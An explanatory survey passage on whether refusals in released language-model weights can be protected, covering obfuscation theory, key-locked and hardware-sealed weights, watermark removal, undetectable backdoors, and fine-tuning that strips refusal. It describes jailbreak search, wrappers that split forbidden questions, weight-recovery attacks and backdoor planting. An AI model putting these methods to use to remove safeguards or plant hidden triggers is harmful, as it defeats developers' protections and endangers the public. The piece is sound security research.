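Canetti and colleagues define security with a test in which the attacker receives an obfuscated program and has to work out which of two similar programs it came from. The attacker also has a helper that will undo the obfuscation of any other program that passes verification. If the attacker could alter the original into a related program that still passed, they could give it to the helper, read the source code and deduce the answer. So if the attacker can't succeed even with the helper, they can't make such alterations. Canetti and colleagues call this security against chosen obfuscation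 attacks, or COA security, and show how to achieve it from a strong form of iO. The older impossibility result doesn't apply to their definition, which compares two obfuscated programs instead of requiring that a simulator with black-box access do as well as the attacker.

They use it to build a watermark. An attacker can still make "jail-broken programs", but any related program that passes verification must carry the original mark, and verification doesn't require a secret key. Their construction covers only certain families of programs, in which a related copy would reveal the original's secret, and a language model isn't obviously in any of them.

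Even if this kind of protection were extended to models, it would do little to prevent private misuse. Someone who removes a model's refusals and runs it at home has no reason to run the check. A company that hosts other people's models might run it and reject altered copies, which would make them harder to distribute openly.

### A model that refuses inside perfect obfuscation

In principle, the same tools apply to neural networks. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) prove in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* that if iO exists for circuits made of logic gates, neural networks can be obfuscated too. The procedure translates the network into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit, and translates the result back into a network. They studied planted behaviours that obfuscation would hide, and describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

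This is because, at the rate of the early iO implementation in the previous section, a model that does 20 billion multiplications to produce one word would take up about 40 billion terabytes once obfuscated.

Suppose a developer released a model M with full VBB protection, which the impossibility theorem does not rule out. The usual ways of removing refusal would stop working because the attacker couldn't see the model's weights or activations. Fine-tuning requires the weights to calculate how a small change in each one would affect the model's errors, and finding a refusal direction requires the activations.

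The login program shows that people can sometimes alter code they don't understand. VBB protection didn't stop Alice from deleting Bob's password because she learned nothing by doing so. But it does help with refusal, because people who remove a refusal want the answer it withholds. Suppose an attacker could alter the obfuscated model so that it answered a forbidden question. They could run the altered model on that question and write down its answer one bit at a time. Each bit would be worked out from the obfuscated code, so by the VBB definition, someone with only black-box access to M could have worked it out almost as reliably, though perhaps with more computation. Tampering therefore can't get an answer out of M that querying couldn't.

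This protection depends on obfuscating the whole model as one program. If the developer obfuscated a filter and a language model separately and then joined them, the attacker could delete the filter and still use the model, just as Alice deleted one of the small programs.

Even iO would be enough to hide information that a model never reveals. Suppose M contains the recipe for a poison but never reveals it, directly or indirectly, on any input. Then there could be another program, M₀, that is the same size and computes the same function but doesn't contain the recipe. If so, no efficient attacker can tell whether they have the obfuscated M or the obfuscated M₀. Extracting the recipe from the obfuscated M would let them tell, so no efficient attacker can extract it.

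The difficulty is the condition "on any input". If one jailbreak works, the answer it elicits is part of the function that M computes, and every obfuscator has to preserve that function. Whether an ideally obfuscated model is secure therefore depends only on whether its refusals withstand every prompt that someone can find.

### Searching for a jailbreak in private

Finding such a prompt would be harder without the weights, but the attacker would have as much time and privacy as they liked. Shevlane points out that a company running a model on its own servers can monitor prompts, limit queries, block users who break the rules, and change the rules later. A developer can do none of this directly once people have their own copies. An attacker could use another program to write and test prompts continuously, and a prompt that worked would keep working on every copy already downloaded.

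The developer would also have to decide which program to obfuscate. A language model continues whatever text it is given. If the released program accepts any text and returns the next word, users can write the opening of a helpful reply themselves and let the model continue it. To prevent this, the developer would have to obfuscate a larger program that takes a request and returns only a finished reply.

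Wrappers make these searches more convenient. A wrapper can reword a refused request, translate it, or divide it into harmless-looking questions and combine the replies. This can find information that M gives in response to other prompts, but it can't add information that M lacks. If M withholds an answer on every input, and nobody can piece it together from other replies, a wrapper can't recover it. In the previous section, a wrapper easily stopped program F from revealing β because it only had to withhold something, whereas removing refusal requires getting a program to reveal more.

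A wrapper can also make a model look compliant without getting any harmful help from it. It could send ordinary requests to M and every refused request to a weaker model with no safeguards. The combined program is as useful as M on ordinary tasks, complies with harmful requests, and costs almost nothing to build. By the three conditions in the first section, it counts as a successful attack unless the harm score H measures how good the harmful answers are, even though the attacker gets only harmful help that the weaker model could already provide. A fair test of removal resistance has to measure harmful help that the attacker couldn't have got without M.

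Finally, an attacker can train a replacement using only M's outputs, which is called distillation. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, observe that distilling a comparable model costs about as much as training one from scratch, and that no lock can stop an attacker who can afford it. The copy would have ordinary, readable weights, so the attacker could fine-tune it freely. It wouldn't contain answers that M never gave, but it might have most of the general ability needed to learn them.

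### Weights that need a key

Nobody can obfuscate a whole language model, so developers have tried less demanding ways to keep people from using or changing its weights. The first section described two of these, MimosaNet and key-encrypted weights. Another, listed in Shevlane's 2022 table of technical methods, is distilling the model into a smaller one with a simpler structure, which conceals the original design and leaves a network less suited to fine-tuning. Shevlane calls controlling a model on users' own machines an "uphill struggle". The policy paper *Beyond the Binary* (2026) still describes one encryption method, Deep-Lock, as early-stage.

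A lock can work by corrupting only a few weights. *NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) changed 275 of the more than 11 million weights in an image classifier, and its accuracy fell to 10 percent, the same as guessing among ten categories. The correct values stay in a protected part of the user's device. However, *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) reports that attackers can now find the altered weights. A normal trained network's weights form a smooth curve when sorted by size, and the altered ones show up as clusters. An attacker can then retrain just those weights and recover an almost perfect copy.

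Fine-tuning by legitimate users also degrades the lock, because it shifts the locked weights. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) proposes withholding a small set of especially important weights as the key and letting authorised users fine-tune only those. Without the key, accuracy fell to nearly random. But the tests covered models that classify images and text, and the method may work less well on models that generate text, where abilities are probably spread across more of the weights.

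All of these locks suit a company with a limited group of customers better than a public release, because every user needs the key. Tiered Language Models require the key for only some abilities. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) train one set of weights to work in two arrangements. Anyone can use the public arrangement. The key is a list of swaps that rearranges about 5 percent of the weights, which gives the model additional abilities.

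The developer has to build this in during the initial training, because rearranging a finished model's weights would ruin it. In that training, the developer updates the swappable weights only through the keyed arrangement, so the public arrangement comes to rely on the other 95 percent. Afterwards the developer trains just the swappable weights on private material, with a penalty for changing what the public model does. In one test with 400 invented biographies as the private material, the keyed model recalled all of them perfectly and the public model recalled none.

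El Feghali and colleagues then let an attacker fine-tune the public model on half of the biographies. After 100 passes through the data, this had recovered none of the other half. Guessing part of the key didn't help much either, since accuracy stayed near zero until more than 90 percent of the swaps were correct. This is a considerable improvement on models that unlock when a password appears in the prompt, because a few examples of the hidden behaviour can be enough to restore it in those models.

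But the public model learned the biographies it was trained on at about the same rate as models that had never seen any. The lock protects private facts that an attacker can't find elsewhere, but someone with suitable training material can still teach it to the public model. The tests also used small models, with 180 million and 650 million parameters, and no cryptographic proof supports the lock. An attacker can partly identify the swappable weights from their size, and El Feghali and colleagues didn't test a systematic search for the right swaps. The key for the larger model takes up less than 13 kilobytes, so an authorised user could leak it in an email.

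### Sealing the model in hardware

A developer can also rely on hardware to keep the weights secret. Many processors include a trusted execution environment, or TEE, a sealed area that the rest of the computer isn't supposed to be able to read. If a model ran entirely inside one, its owner could use it but not see or edit its weights. That would come closer to the perfectly obfuscated model than any software lock does, although jailbreaks would still work.

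The sealed areas on ordinary devices are too small and slow to run a language model, so designers keep the lighter computation inside and send the large matrix multiplications to an ordinary graphics chip, with the weights disguised. For a layer with input X and weights W, the sealed area sends the chip a disguised version of W, the chip multiplies X by it, and the sealed area corrects the result to get XW.

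Undoing the disguise has to take little computation. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that adding a matrix R of random numbers to W would hide the weights well, but the sealed area would then have to calculate XR and subtract it, which takes as much work as calculating XW. Designers have instead settled for shuffling the columns of W, rescaling them, or adding patterns simple enough to subtract quickly.

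Those simple patterns have been a weakness. A 2025 scheme called ArrowCloak replaces each column wᵢ with pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv and then shuffles the columns. The numbers pᵢ and qᵢ differ between columns, but every column in a matrix shares the same v. The attack in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used this repetition to estimate the direction of v and remove it. It then matched the columns to those of the public model that the protected one was fine-tuned from, and rebuilt the weights. On classification tasks, the rebuilt models agreed with the originals on 94 to 99.5 percent of test inputs. The attack didn't need secrets, training data or queries to the protected model.

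ArrowCloak's designers argued that breaking it would amount to solving learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is hard. Liu and colleagues found that the argument ran in the wrong direction, because the designers had rewritten their scheme to look like the hard problem when they needed to show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve the problem.

Zhou, Li and colleagues showed that several published disguises are combinations of the same four operations, and they built a single attack that copies models protected by ArrowCloak and two other recent schemes. They then added two new operations, which made the copies roughly as good as what an attacker could get from black-box access, but they tested this defence only against their existing attack, not one adapted to it. *Amulet* (2025) has a better theoretical basis, with a proof that the disguised weights reveal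 nothing about the originals, but a model it protects takes up to 4.8 times as long to run as an unprotected one.

These researchers wanted to prevent the theft of valuable models, and they measured how well the copies performed. Their results still matter for refusal, because an attacker who recovers the weights can fine-tune them like those of any other released model. The attacks on ArrowCloak and similar schemes also relied on comparison with a public version of the model. A developer who had never released a related model would give attackers less to compare against.

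Newer server chips from Nvidia can seal the graphics processor as well, so the weights never have to leave the protected area. Nvidia says this allows customers to run Google's Gemini models in their own data centres. Gemini isn't a released model in the sense used here, since customers get a sealed copy on approved equipment. But sealed hardware is probably the most practical way currently to let people run a model on their own premises without giving them access to its weights.

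The sealed hardware can be broken too. In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that the researchers had extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. Some of those keys are used to prove to outsiders that a machine is sealed. With them, the researchers could also defeat Nvidia's protection and run AI software without any sealing. A developer who sends a model only to machines that provide this proof could therefore be tricked into sending it to one that isn't sealed.

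According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine. That makes it less of a concern for a cloud company with guarded buildings, but a customer who owns the server already has physical access. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. If even one customer extracted the weights and published them, better hardware could no longer keep that model's weights secret.

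### What users give up

According to Sakamoto and colleagues, open weights let people run the model on different hardware and software, inspect and audit it, build on it, and fine-tune it. With perfect obfuscation, users could still run the model on their own machines and keep their data private, but they would lose most of the other benefits. Canetti and colleagues note that checking an obfuscated program essentially means trying inputs and looking at the outputs, so users would have to trust that the developer had put nothing harmful inside. Sealed hardware also ties users to particular chips. A Tiered Language Model takes less away from its public users, because they can still read and fine-tune the public arrangement.

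Sakamoto and colleagues tried to restrict only fine-tuning, without hiding anything. Their method, DLR-Lock, replaces certain blocks of a model with chains of about 140 very thin layers that do nearly the same job. Running the model still takes fairly little memory, because the computer can discard each intermediate result after using it, but training has to keep those results or calculate them again. On a model with 600 million parameters, fine-tuning the locked version to its best result took at least 6.4 times as much computation as getting the unlocked version to the same point. The lock also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 40.3 to 36.8 percent. It hinders all fine-tuning, so a hospital that wants to teach the model its own terminology faces the same extra computation as someone trying to remove its refusals.

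## Can a mark or a planted behaviour be made impossible to delete?

A watermark is a mark that a developer puts into a program to recognise copies of it. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs its maker knows how to construct. Both become useless once somebody can delete them, so the researchers who design them have had to study deletion. Their results depend heavily on whether the planted feature changes what the program computes, and on whether the person deleting it can find or recognise the inputs where it appears.

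### Defining a watermark

Software vendors have long hoped that obfuscation would protect watermarks. A vendor could give each customer's copy a slightly different quirk and then obfuscate the code so that the customer couldn't find it. Barak and colleagues examined this idea in the same paper in which they ruled out virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation.

Their watermarking scheme has two algorithms that use a secret key K. Mark takes a program C and a message m, such as the customer's name, and returns a marked program. Extract takes any program and returns either a message or the answer "no mark". The scheme has to meet five conditions:

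- Functionality: the marked program computes the same function as C.
- Polynomial slowdown: the marked program is at most polynomially larger than C, the message and the key together.
- Extraction: Extract recovers m from the marked program.
- Meaningfulness: given a program that nobody marked, Extract almost always answers "no mark".
- Fragility: nobody can remove the mark without changing what the program does.

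"Fragility" is a confusing name, since it describes a mark that is hard to remove. It also needs a careful definition, because some programs are so simple that anyone can rewrite them from scratch. If a program multiplies its input by a fixed number, one query reveals the number, and the attacker can write a fresh copy with no mark. The definition therefore compares an attacker A, who has the marked code, with a simulator S, who can only query C. For every efficient A there must be an efficient S such that, for every C and m,

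- Pr[A outputs an equivalent of C from which Extract doesn't recover m] ≤ Pr[S outputs an equivalent of C] + α

Here α is negligible, and an equivalent of C is any program that computes the same function. Having the marked code should give an attacker no more help in obtaining a clean copy than querying the program would.

No scheme can meet this definition for every program. The counterexample is the self-revealing program from the impossibility proof for VBB obfuscation. Anyone can recover its original source code from any working version. An attacker with a marked copy can therefore recover the source as it was before marking, so Extract finds nothing, but the simulator can't write an equivalent program.

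### Using an obfuscator to remove the mark

That proof concerns one peculiar program, so Barak and colleagues also tried the weakest requirement they could think of. In an "occasional" watermarking scheme, every attacker only has to fail now and then, on at least one program and message. They found that even this is incompatible with efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). The attacker simply runs an iO obfuscator O on the marked program, and the argument goes as follows:

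1. O preserves what the program computes, so the attack succeeds whenever the mark disappears.
2. Suppose the scheme works, and for some program C the mark survives 1 time in 100.
3. Now take the unmarked C, add useless code until it is as long as the marked version, and run O on that. Extract almost never finds a mark in the result.
4. The two programs given to O were the same size and computed the same function, so nobody should be able to tell the results apart. But Extract finds a mark in one about 1 percent of the time and in the other almost never, which is a far larger difference than iO allows.

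If efficient iO exists, as cryptographers now have good reason to believe, then no such watermark exists. An attacker can remove the mark without having the key or knowing whether the program is marked. The slow obfuscator described earlier shows why. It replaces each program with the alphabetically first equivalent one, so marked and unmarked copies come out as the same text.

### A mark on a few inputs

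The argument fails if the marked program is allowed to compute a slightly different function from the original. Barak and colleagues noticed this and suggested that a vendor might mark a program by changing its output on a random input and using an obfuscator to hide the change.

Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues (2016) proved in *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities* that, if iO exists, a scheme of this kind works for certain cryptographic programs. One example is a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to turn each input into an output that looks random. The marked program is wrong on so few inputs that nobody will come across one in ordinary use. Yet an attacker who has its code can't produce an unmarked program that is right on even a small fraction of inputs.

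Roughly, the vendor alters a program's outputs on a hidden set of inputs. The key for adding marks is secret, but the key for detecting them is public, so anyone, including an attacker, can generate inputs from this set, run a suspect program on them and look for the altered outputs. But the attacker can't write a program that recognises these inputs, because they look like any other random inputs. The attacker could spoil outputs at random, but would have to spoil nearly all of them to be sure of erasing the mark. Rewriting the code doesn't help either, because any rewrite that preserves the program's function also preserves the altered outputs.

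Allowing a few errors reverses the outcome because iO erases differences in code that don't affect the function but preserves those that do. An attacker can therefore use iO to remove a mark that is only in the code, but if the mark is in the function, the vendor can use iO to keep attackers from recognising the inputs that carry it.

The proof doesn't extend easily to language models because, unlike a pseudorandom function, a language model can be copied from its outputs by distillation. The new model is unlikely to reproduce a few odd replies that never appeared in its training data. In this respect a language model is more like the program that multiplies by a fixed number, though copying it takes far more queries and computation.

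### Marks in the weights of real networks

Developers of neural networks use both kinds of mark. Some train a model to respond unusually to a special set of inputs, so the owner can check for those responses with black-box access. Others put a message into the weights or activations. An owner who suspects theft might first collect evidence by querying the suspect model, then get a court order to inspect its weights.

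A message in the weights need not affect the model's outputs, so the theory suggests that someone could erase it by rewriting the network without changing its function. iO is far too slow for this, but Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* that a much cruder rewriting was enough. They added "dummy neurons", which change a network's structure but leave every output the same.

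The simplest dummy neuron has outgoing weights of zero, so nothing it computes reaches the next layer, but this makes it easy to spot. Two less obvious methods are to add a group of neurons whose contributions cancel out and to split an existing neuron in two. For example, if a neuron contributes 6 to the next layer, two copies that contribute 2 and 4 can replace it. The attacker then rescales the new neurons' weights to resemble the others and shuffles the order of the neurons. None of this requires training, data or any knowledge of the watermark. In earlier attacks, pruning had to delete so many weights that it damaged the model, and fine-tuning needed suitable data and computing power.

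Yan and colleagues tested nine published schemes on networks that classify images, generate them or write captions for them. They marked each network with the phrase "this is my signature", attacked it by adding neurons, and measured the share of the mark's bits that came out wrong. An error rate of about 50 percent is no better than guessing. After adjusting for each scheme's own threshold for recognising a mark, they found that adding fewer than 5 percent extra neurons removed the mark in most cases. The networks worked exactly as well as before. One image classifier, for example, kept its accuracy of 91.55 percent while its mark became unreadable. DeepIPR, a scheme designed to withstand earlier attacks, had an error rate of 51.25 percent after the attackers added 50 percent more neurons.

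Some of these failures occurred because several extraction procedures multiply the weights by a fixed matrix, which no longer fits when a layer has extra neurons. Yan and colleagues gave the schemes a workaround that let extraction continue, but most still failed. One scheme stores a QR code in the pattern of a network's remaining connections. Adding 1 percent more neurons made the code unreadable under the original procedure, but the mark held up with the workaround. Better extraction may therefore rescue some marks. Yan and colleagues also describe a way to find and merge the dummy neurons, but it restored the mark only when the investigator had the original model for comparison.

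A mark in the model's behaviour would survive this kind of rewriting. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) describes a separate program that runs beside an image classifier and checks each image for a hidden message with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can verify. If the signature is valid, the program replaces the classifier's answer with a wrong answer set in advance. Fine-tuning the classifier doesn't weaken the mark, because the program doesn't use the classifier's weights.

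Ngo and colleagues' proofs, however, assume an attacker with only black-box access. A thief who has the file can look for the checker and delete it, as with any filter shipped with a model. They acknowledge that even a black-box attacker can distil an unmarked copy and propose limiting the number of queries, but that isn't possible once a model is released.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

The signature checker comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which treats it as a threat. In the paper's example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and sells applicants instructions for getting approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount they request.

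In their first construction, the model contains the public half of a signature key, and the company keeps the secret half. An input triggers the backdoor when its altered details encode a valid signature. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, even with full access to the code, so testing the model's behaviour won't reveal the backdoor. But someone who reads the code may well notice the signature checker, so the backdoor is undetectable only to people who can query the model but not inspect it.

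A second construction is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights, though it works only for certain small networks. In these networks, each unit in the hidden layer computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input, g is a list of random numbers and b is a random offset. Training leaves g and b alone and only decides how to combine the units. The dishonest company first chooses a secret list s, then picks each g so that g·s is extremely close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to an input now shifts every cosine by half a turn:

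- cos(2π(g·(x + s) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b))

Every unit changes sign, so the model's decision flips. To detect the backdoor, the bank would have to tell the rigged random numbers from genuine ones, which is as hard as a lattice problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The company can use the agreed data and follow the agreed training procedure exactly, because it only needs to control the random numbers. However, anyone who sees an input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other and learn s.

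Kalavasis and colleagues extended undetectability to any neural network that its developer obfuscates with iO before release. Their backdoor contains a check that someone with the secret seed can pass. If the check were impossible to pass, the program would compute the same function as the honest model, and iO would make the two indistinguishable. The real backdoor differs from that version only in one stored value, which a generator produces from the secret seed. The generator's outputs look random, so nobody can tell from this value that the check can be passed.

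### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

A backdoor that nobody can find may still be easy to destroy. The bank in the example could train the model a little further on its own data and hope to disrupt whatever the company had planted.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues found that the signature backdoor usually survives further training. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the model's errors. On any input without a valid signature, the checker answers "invalid", and tiny changes to its weights don't alter that answer. The gradients of those weights are therefore zero, so training doesn't change them. To get nonzero gradients, the bank would have to train on inputs with valid signatures, which it can't produce.

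They then proved, more generally, that for any network N that gives yes-or-no answers, there is a network N′ that gives the same answers and that gradient descent can't change at all, whatever data and training objective someone uses. N′ consists of three copies of N side by side and a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight in one copy can alter at most that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. Small changes to the final unit's weights don't alter the result either. Gradient descent adjusts each weight based on the effect of changing that weight alone, and since every such effect is zero, the weights stay the same. N′ is about three times as large as N and has one more layer.

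This proves complete resistance to one method of tampering. The construction would protect a refusal just as well as a backdoor if the network only output yes or no. But anyone who looks at N′ can see the three copies. They can delete two of them and the vote, leaving N, which lacks this protection. They could also make the same change in two copies at once. A developer could correctly cite this proof to claim that a model "resists fine-tuning", but the construction would stop almost nobody with white-box access.

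Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe a backdoor that is well protected against fine-tuning, but someone reading the code might spot it. They also describe a backdoor hidden in the random numbers that no reader can spot, but they leave open whether it could survive further training.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The same paper describes a partial defence that doesn't require the bank to detect the backdoor. The bank runs the model on many copies of an application, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. If the trigger is small compared with the noise, the average is nearly the same with or without the trigger. But the bank has to guess how large the trigger might be, and more noise makes the model less accurate. A company that knows the noise level can plant a backdoor with a larger trigger.

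Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove every backdoor from a model without looking for any. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there were none.

Their starting point is an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y, choose a random number u and compute

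- P(P(x + u) + P(y − u))

where each P(...) means asking the program to do that sum. The u cancels out, so the answer should be x + y. All three calls are right about 61 percent of the time, since 0.85³ ≈ 0.61. Repeating the calculation with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. If P gave a wrong answer for the particular pair x and y, that no longer matters, because the user never asks about that pair directly.

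Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define success for machine learning models by comparison with a source of clean models that the defender specifies, such as the models it would get by doing the training itself. A defence is secure if its result is essentially the same as a model from that source, no matter which model the attacker supplied. The supplied model has to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few random examples. The defence also has to use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could just train one. Like the alphabetical obfuscator, the defence replaces whatever the other party supplied with a standard version and so discards any choices that party made.

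One of their defences applies when the true answers are close to a function made up of a few strong patterns, such as a shallow decision tree. Any accurate model must contain those patterns at noticeable strength, whatever else its maker put in it. The defender finds the patterns by querying the suspect model, measures their strength again on fresh data, and builds a clean model from the new measurements.

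Another defence applies when the true answer is close to a linear function of n input numbers. To check the answer for an input x*, the defender picks two random points that lie on a line with x*, asks the model about both and extrapolates from its answers to x*. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. Each point on its own must look like an ordinary random input, where the model is usually right. Points picked evenly along the line don't meet this requirement. In a 100-dimensional ball, only one random point in 2^100 falls within half the radius of the centre, but half of the points picked evenly along a radius do. The number of queries doesn't grow with n, and the defender needs no new data, whereas learning the function from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to n. However, extrapolation can multiply the model's ordinary errors by about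 n, and a similar defence for polynomials multiplies them by much more.

All these defences use only black-box access, and they work even on cryptographically undetectable backdoors. But they rely on knowing something about the structure of the true answers, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Nobody has a comparable description of what a language model should say. Still, the proofs show that a backdoor can be removable even if nobody can detect it, and their approach might one day extend to more realistic models.

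### A backdoor that every honest model also has

The backdoors described so far stay hidden because finding them would take too much computation. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, built one that would stay mostly hidden even from someone with unlimited computing power.

The method applies to networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix A that compresses n input numbers into a smaller number m. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, and the later layers must neither exaggerate nor shrink differences too much. Before drawing A, the trainer picks a secret list z of n values, each +1 or −1, and then draws each row of A at random from those whose product with z is almost zero. A(x + z) is therefore almost equal to Ax, so the network gives nearly identical outputs for x and x + z even though every input number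 has changed. In a test on pictures of clothing, the network placed a picture of an ankle boot and an altered copy of it much closer together than pictures of two ordinary boots.

The rigged matrix is hard to recognise because honest matrices nearly always have some list like z too, but nobody can find it, on standard assumptions about lattice problems. The trainer hasn't added anything unusual to the model and only knows a secret about it. The remaining statistical difference between honest and rigged models is about √(m/n), leaving out a logarithmic factor. If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, the difference is about 0.1, so the best possible test would be roughly 10 percentage points more likely to flag a rigged model than an honest one. The secret's power grows with 2^(n/m), which is 2^100 here.

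The earlier backdoor, hidden in random cosines, lacks that power. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, someone without its key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively than those made with the key.

An honest trainer could also use z as a watermark. To prove ownership, the trainer reveals z. Anyone can then check with two queries that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for a list of zeros. No one but the trainer could have produced a list with this property.

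Their theorem is about finding z, but a rough calculation suggests that removing its effect could be easy. Suppose someone adds random noise of about 0.01 to each weight in the network with 10,000 inputs, where the weights in A are typically around 1 in size. The first layer's outputs on a typical input change by only about 1 percent, but the noise adds up over the 10,000 entries of z, so each entry of Az goes from almost zero to about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. Anyone can get outputs that close together by changing a single input number by 1, so knowing z would no longer give the trainer a special power or prove ownership. If this is right, a mark that is almost undetectable in principle could be removed by someone who doesn't know it exists.

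Other backdoors may be harder to remove. Bogdanov and colleagues mention another 2026 design, for image classifiers, that survived several defences applied after training in its makers' tests. That design has no comparable proof that its backdoor is statistically undetectable.

### What the person removing refusal can do

People who remove refusals are in a different position from people who remove watermarks or backdoors:

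| Target | What has to stay the same | Can the attacker find the inputs that matter? | Can the attacker check for success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark (2016 design) | The program's function, or nearly all of it | They can generate some, but can't write a program that recognises them | Yes, with the public detection key |
| Backdoor | Answers to ordinary inputs | Not without the maker's secret | Usually not |
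| Refusal | The model's useful abilities | Yes, by writing a harmful request | Yes, by reading the reply |

Planted behaviours are best protected when the attacker can't recognise or can't produce the inputs that trigger them. An attacker can generate marked inputs for the 2016 watermark, but can't write a program that tells them apart from other inputs and treats them differently. The signature checker survives fine-tuning because nobody without the secret key can write a training example that activates it. A refusal has to respond to requests that users write themselves, so an attacker can recognise the relevant inputs and produce as many as they like. Training on those requests generally produces nonzero gradients, and the attacker can test whether the attack worked by asking the altered model a forbidden question.

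A developer could train a model to refuse only when the prompt contains a secret signature. That refusal might be very hard to remove by fine-tuning, but it would never stop anyone from getting an answer.

The attacks on watermarks don't work against refusal either. Removing refusal requires changing the model's function, and running iO on a model or adding dummy neurons to it leaves its function unchanged.

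The closest parallel is correcting a faulty program by running it on other inputs. To an attacker, a refusal is a wrong answer on a particular set of inputs, and the previous section's wrapper avoids those inputs in much the same way by splitting up the forbidden question. The addition example works because any sum can be rewritten as sums of random numbers. There is no such general method for harmful questions, so the attacker must find a suitable way to split each one.

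Removing refusal is harder than erasing a watermark in one respect, because whoever removes a refusal needs a correct and useful answer in its place. This adds little difficulty only if the model has already learned the answer. Someone erasing a watermark can replace the altered outputs with anything, even nonsense, because so few inputs carry the mark.

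## How is refusal removed from released weights, and does any secret stand in the way?

Fine-tuning removes refusal from a released model quickly and cheaply. After a little extra training on compliant replies, the model answers requests it used to decline. In 2023, researchers first measured how little training this takes, and experiments on newer models have had much the same result.

### Why refusal training is shallow

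Refusal training changes when a model answers but leaves most of its knowledge in place. The model gained that knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learned to predict text, and Casper and colleagues note that such knowledge is hard to remove later.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes refusal training as solving a routing problem. The model already represents harmful content internally, and safety training connects those representations to a refusal instead of an answer. Further training can break that connection without damaging much else.

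The developer also has a harder job than the attacker. The developer has to teach the model to decline a question about poisoning a neighbour but answer one about treating a poisoned child, and almost every subject requires similar distinctions. The attacker wants the model to answer everything, so doesn't have to teach it any. This probably explains much of the difference in scale that Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Shadow Alignment*, where 100 examples undid safety training that had used about 100,000.

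### The first measurements

Three teams reported this weakness in October 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples. The training cost less than $0.20, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction.

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned a released model that Meta had given extensive safety training. With one graphics processor and less than $200, they reduced its refusal rate to about 1 percent on two sets of harmful requests. The model kept its abilities on two general tests.

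Yang and colleagues got similar results with eight models from five organisations, using an hour of computing on one processor. The altered models also complied with kinds of harmful request that the examples hadn't covered, and did so in French and Chinese, although all the examples were in English. A hundred short examples can't have taught a model answers on subjects the examples never mentioned, so it must have had those answers already.

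### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0 percent, and it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

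They then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the original model scored about zero because it always refused. The retrained model did better than the human experts, who scored about 20 percent. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to web browsing.

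The hacking scores hardly changed because the original model had never refused those tasks. The retrained model did slightly better on professional-level competition problems, but the difference was within the margin of error. Without hints, no version of the model could complete any of the simulated attacks on computer networks. Removing refusals gives an attacker the abilities that the refusals blocked, which were substantial in biology and almost nonexistent in hacking.

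The retrained model scored no better than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on the hacking tests and on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained gpt-oss didn't reach that level either. This part of OpenAI's case for release did not rely on the model's refusals, because OpenAI assumed that an attacker would remove them.

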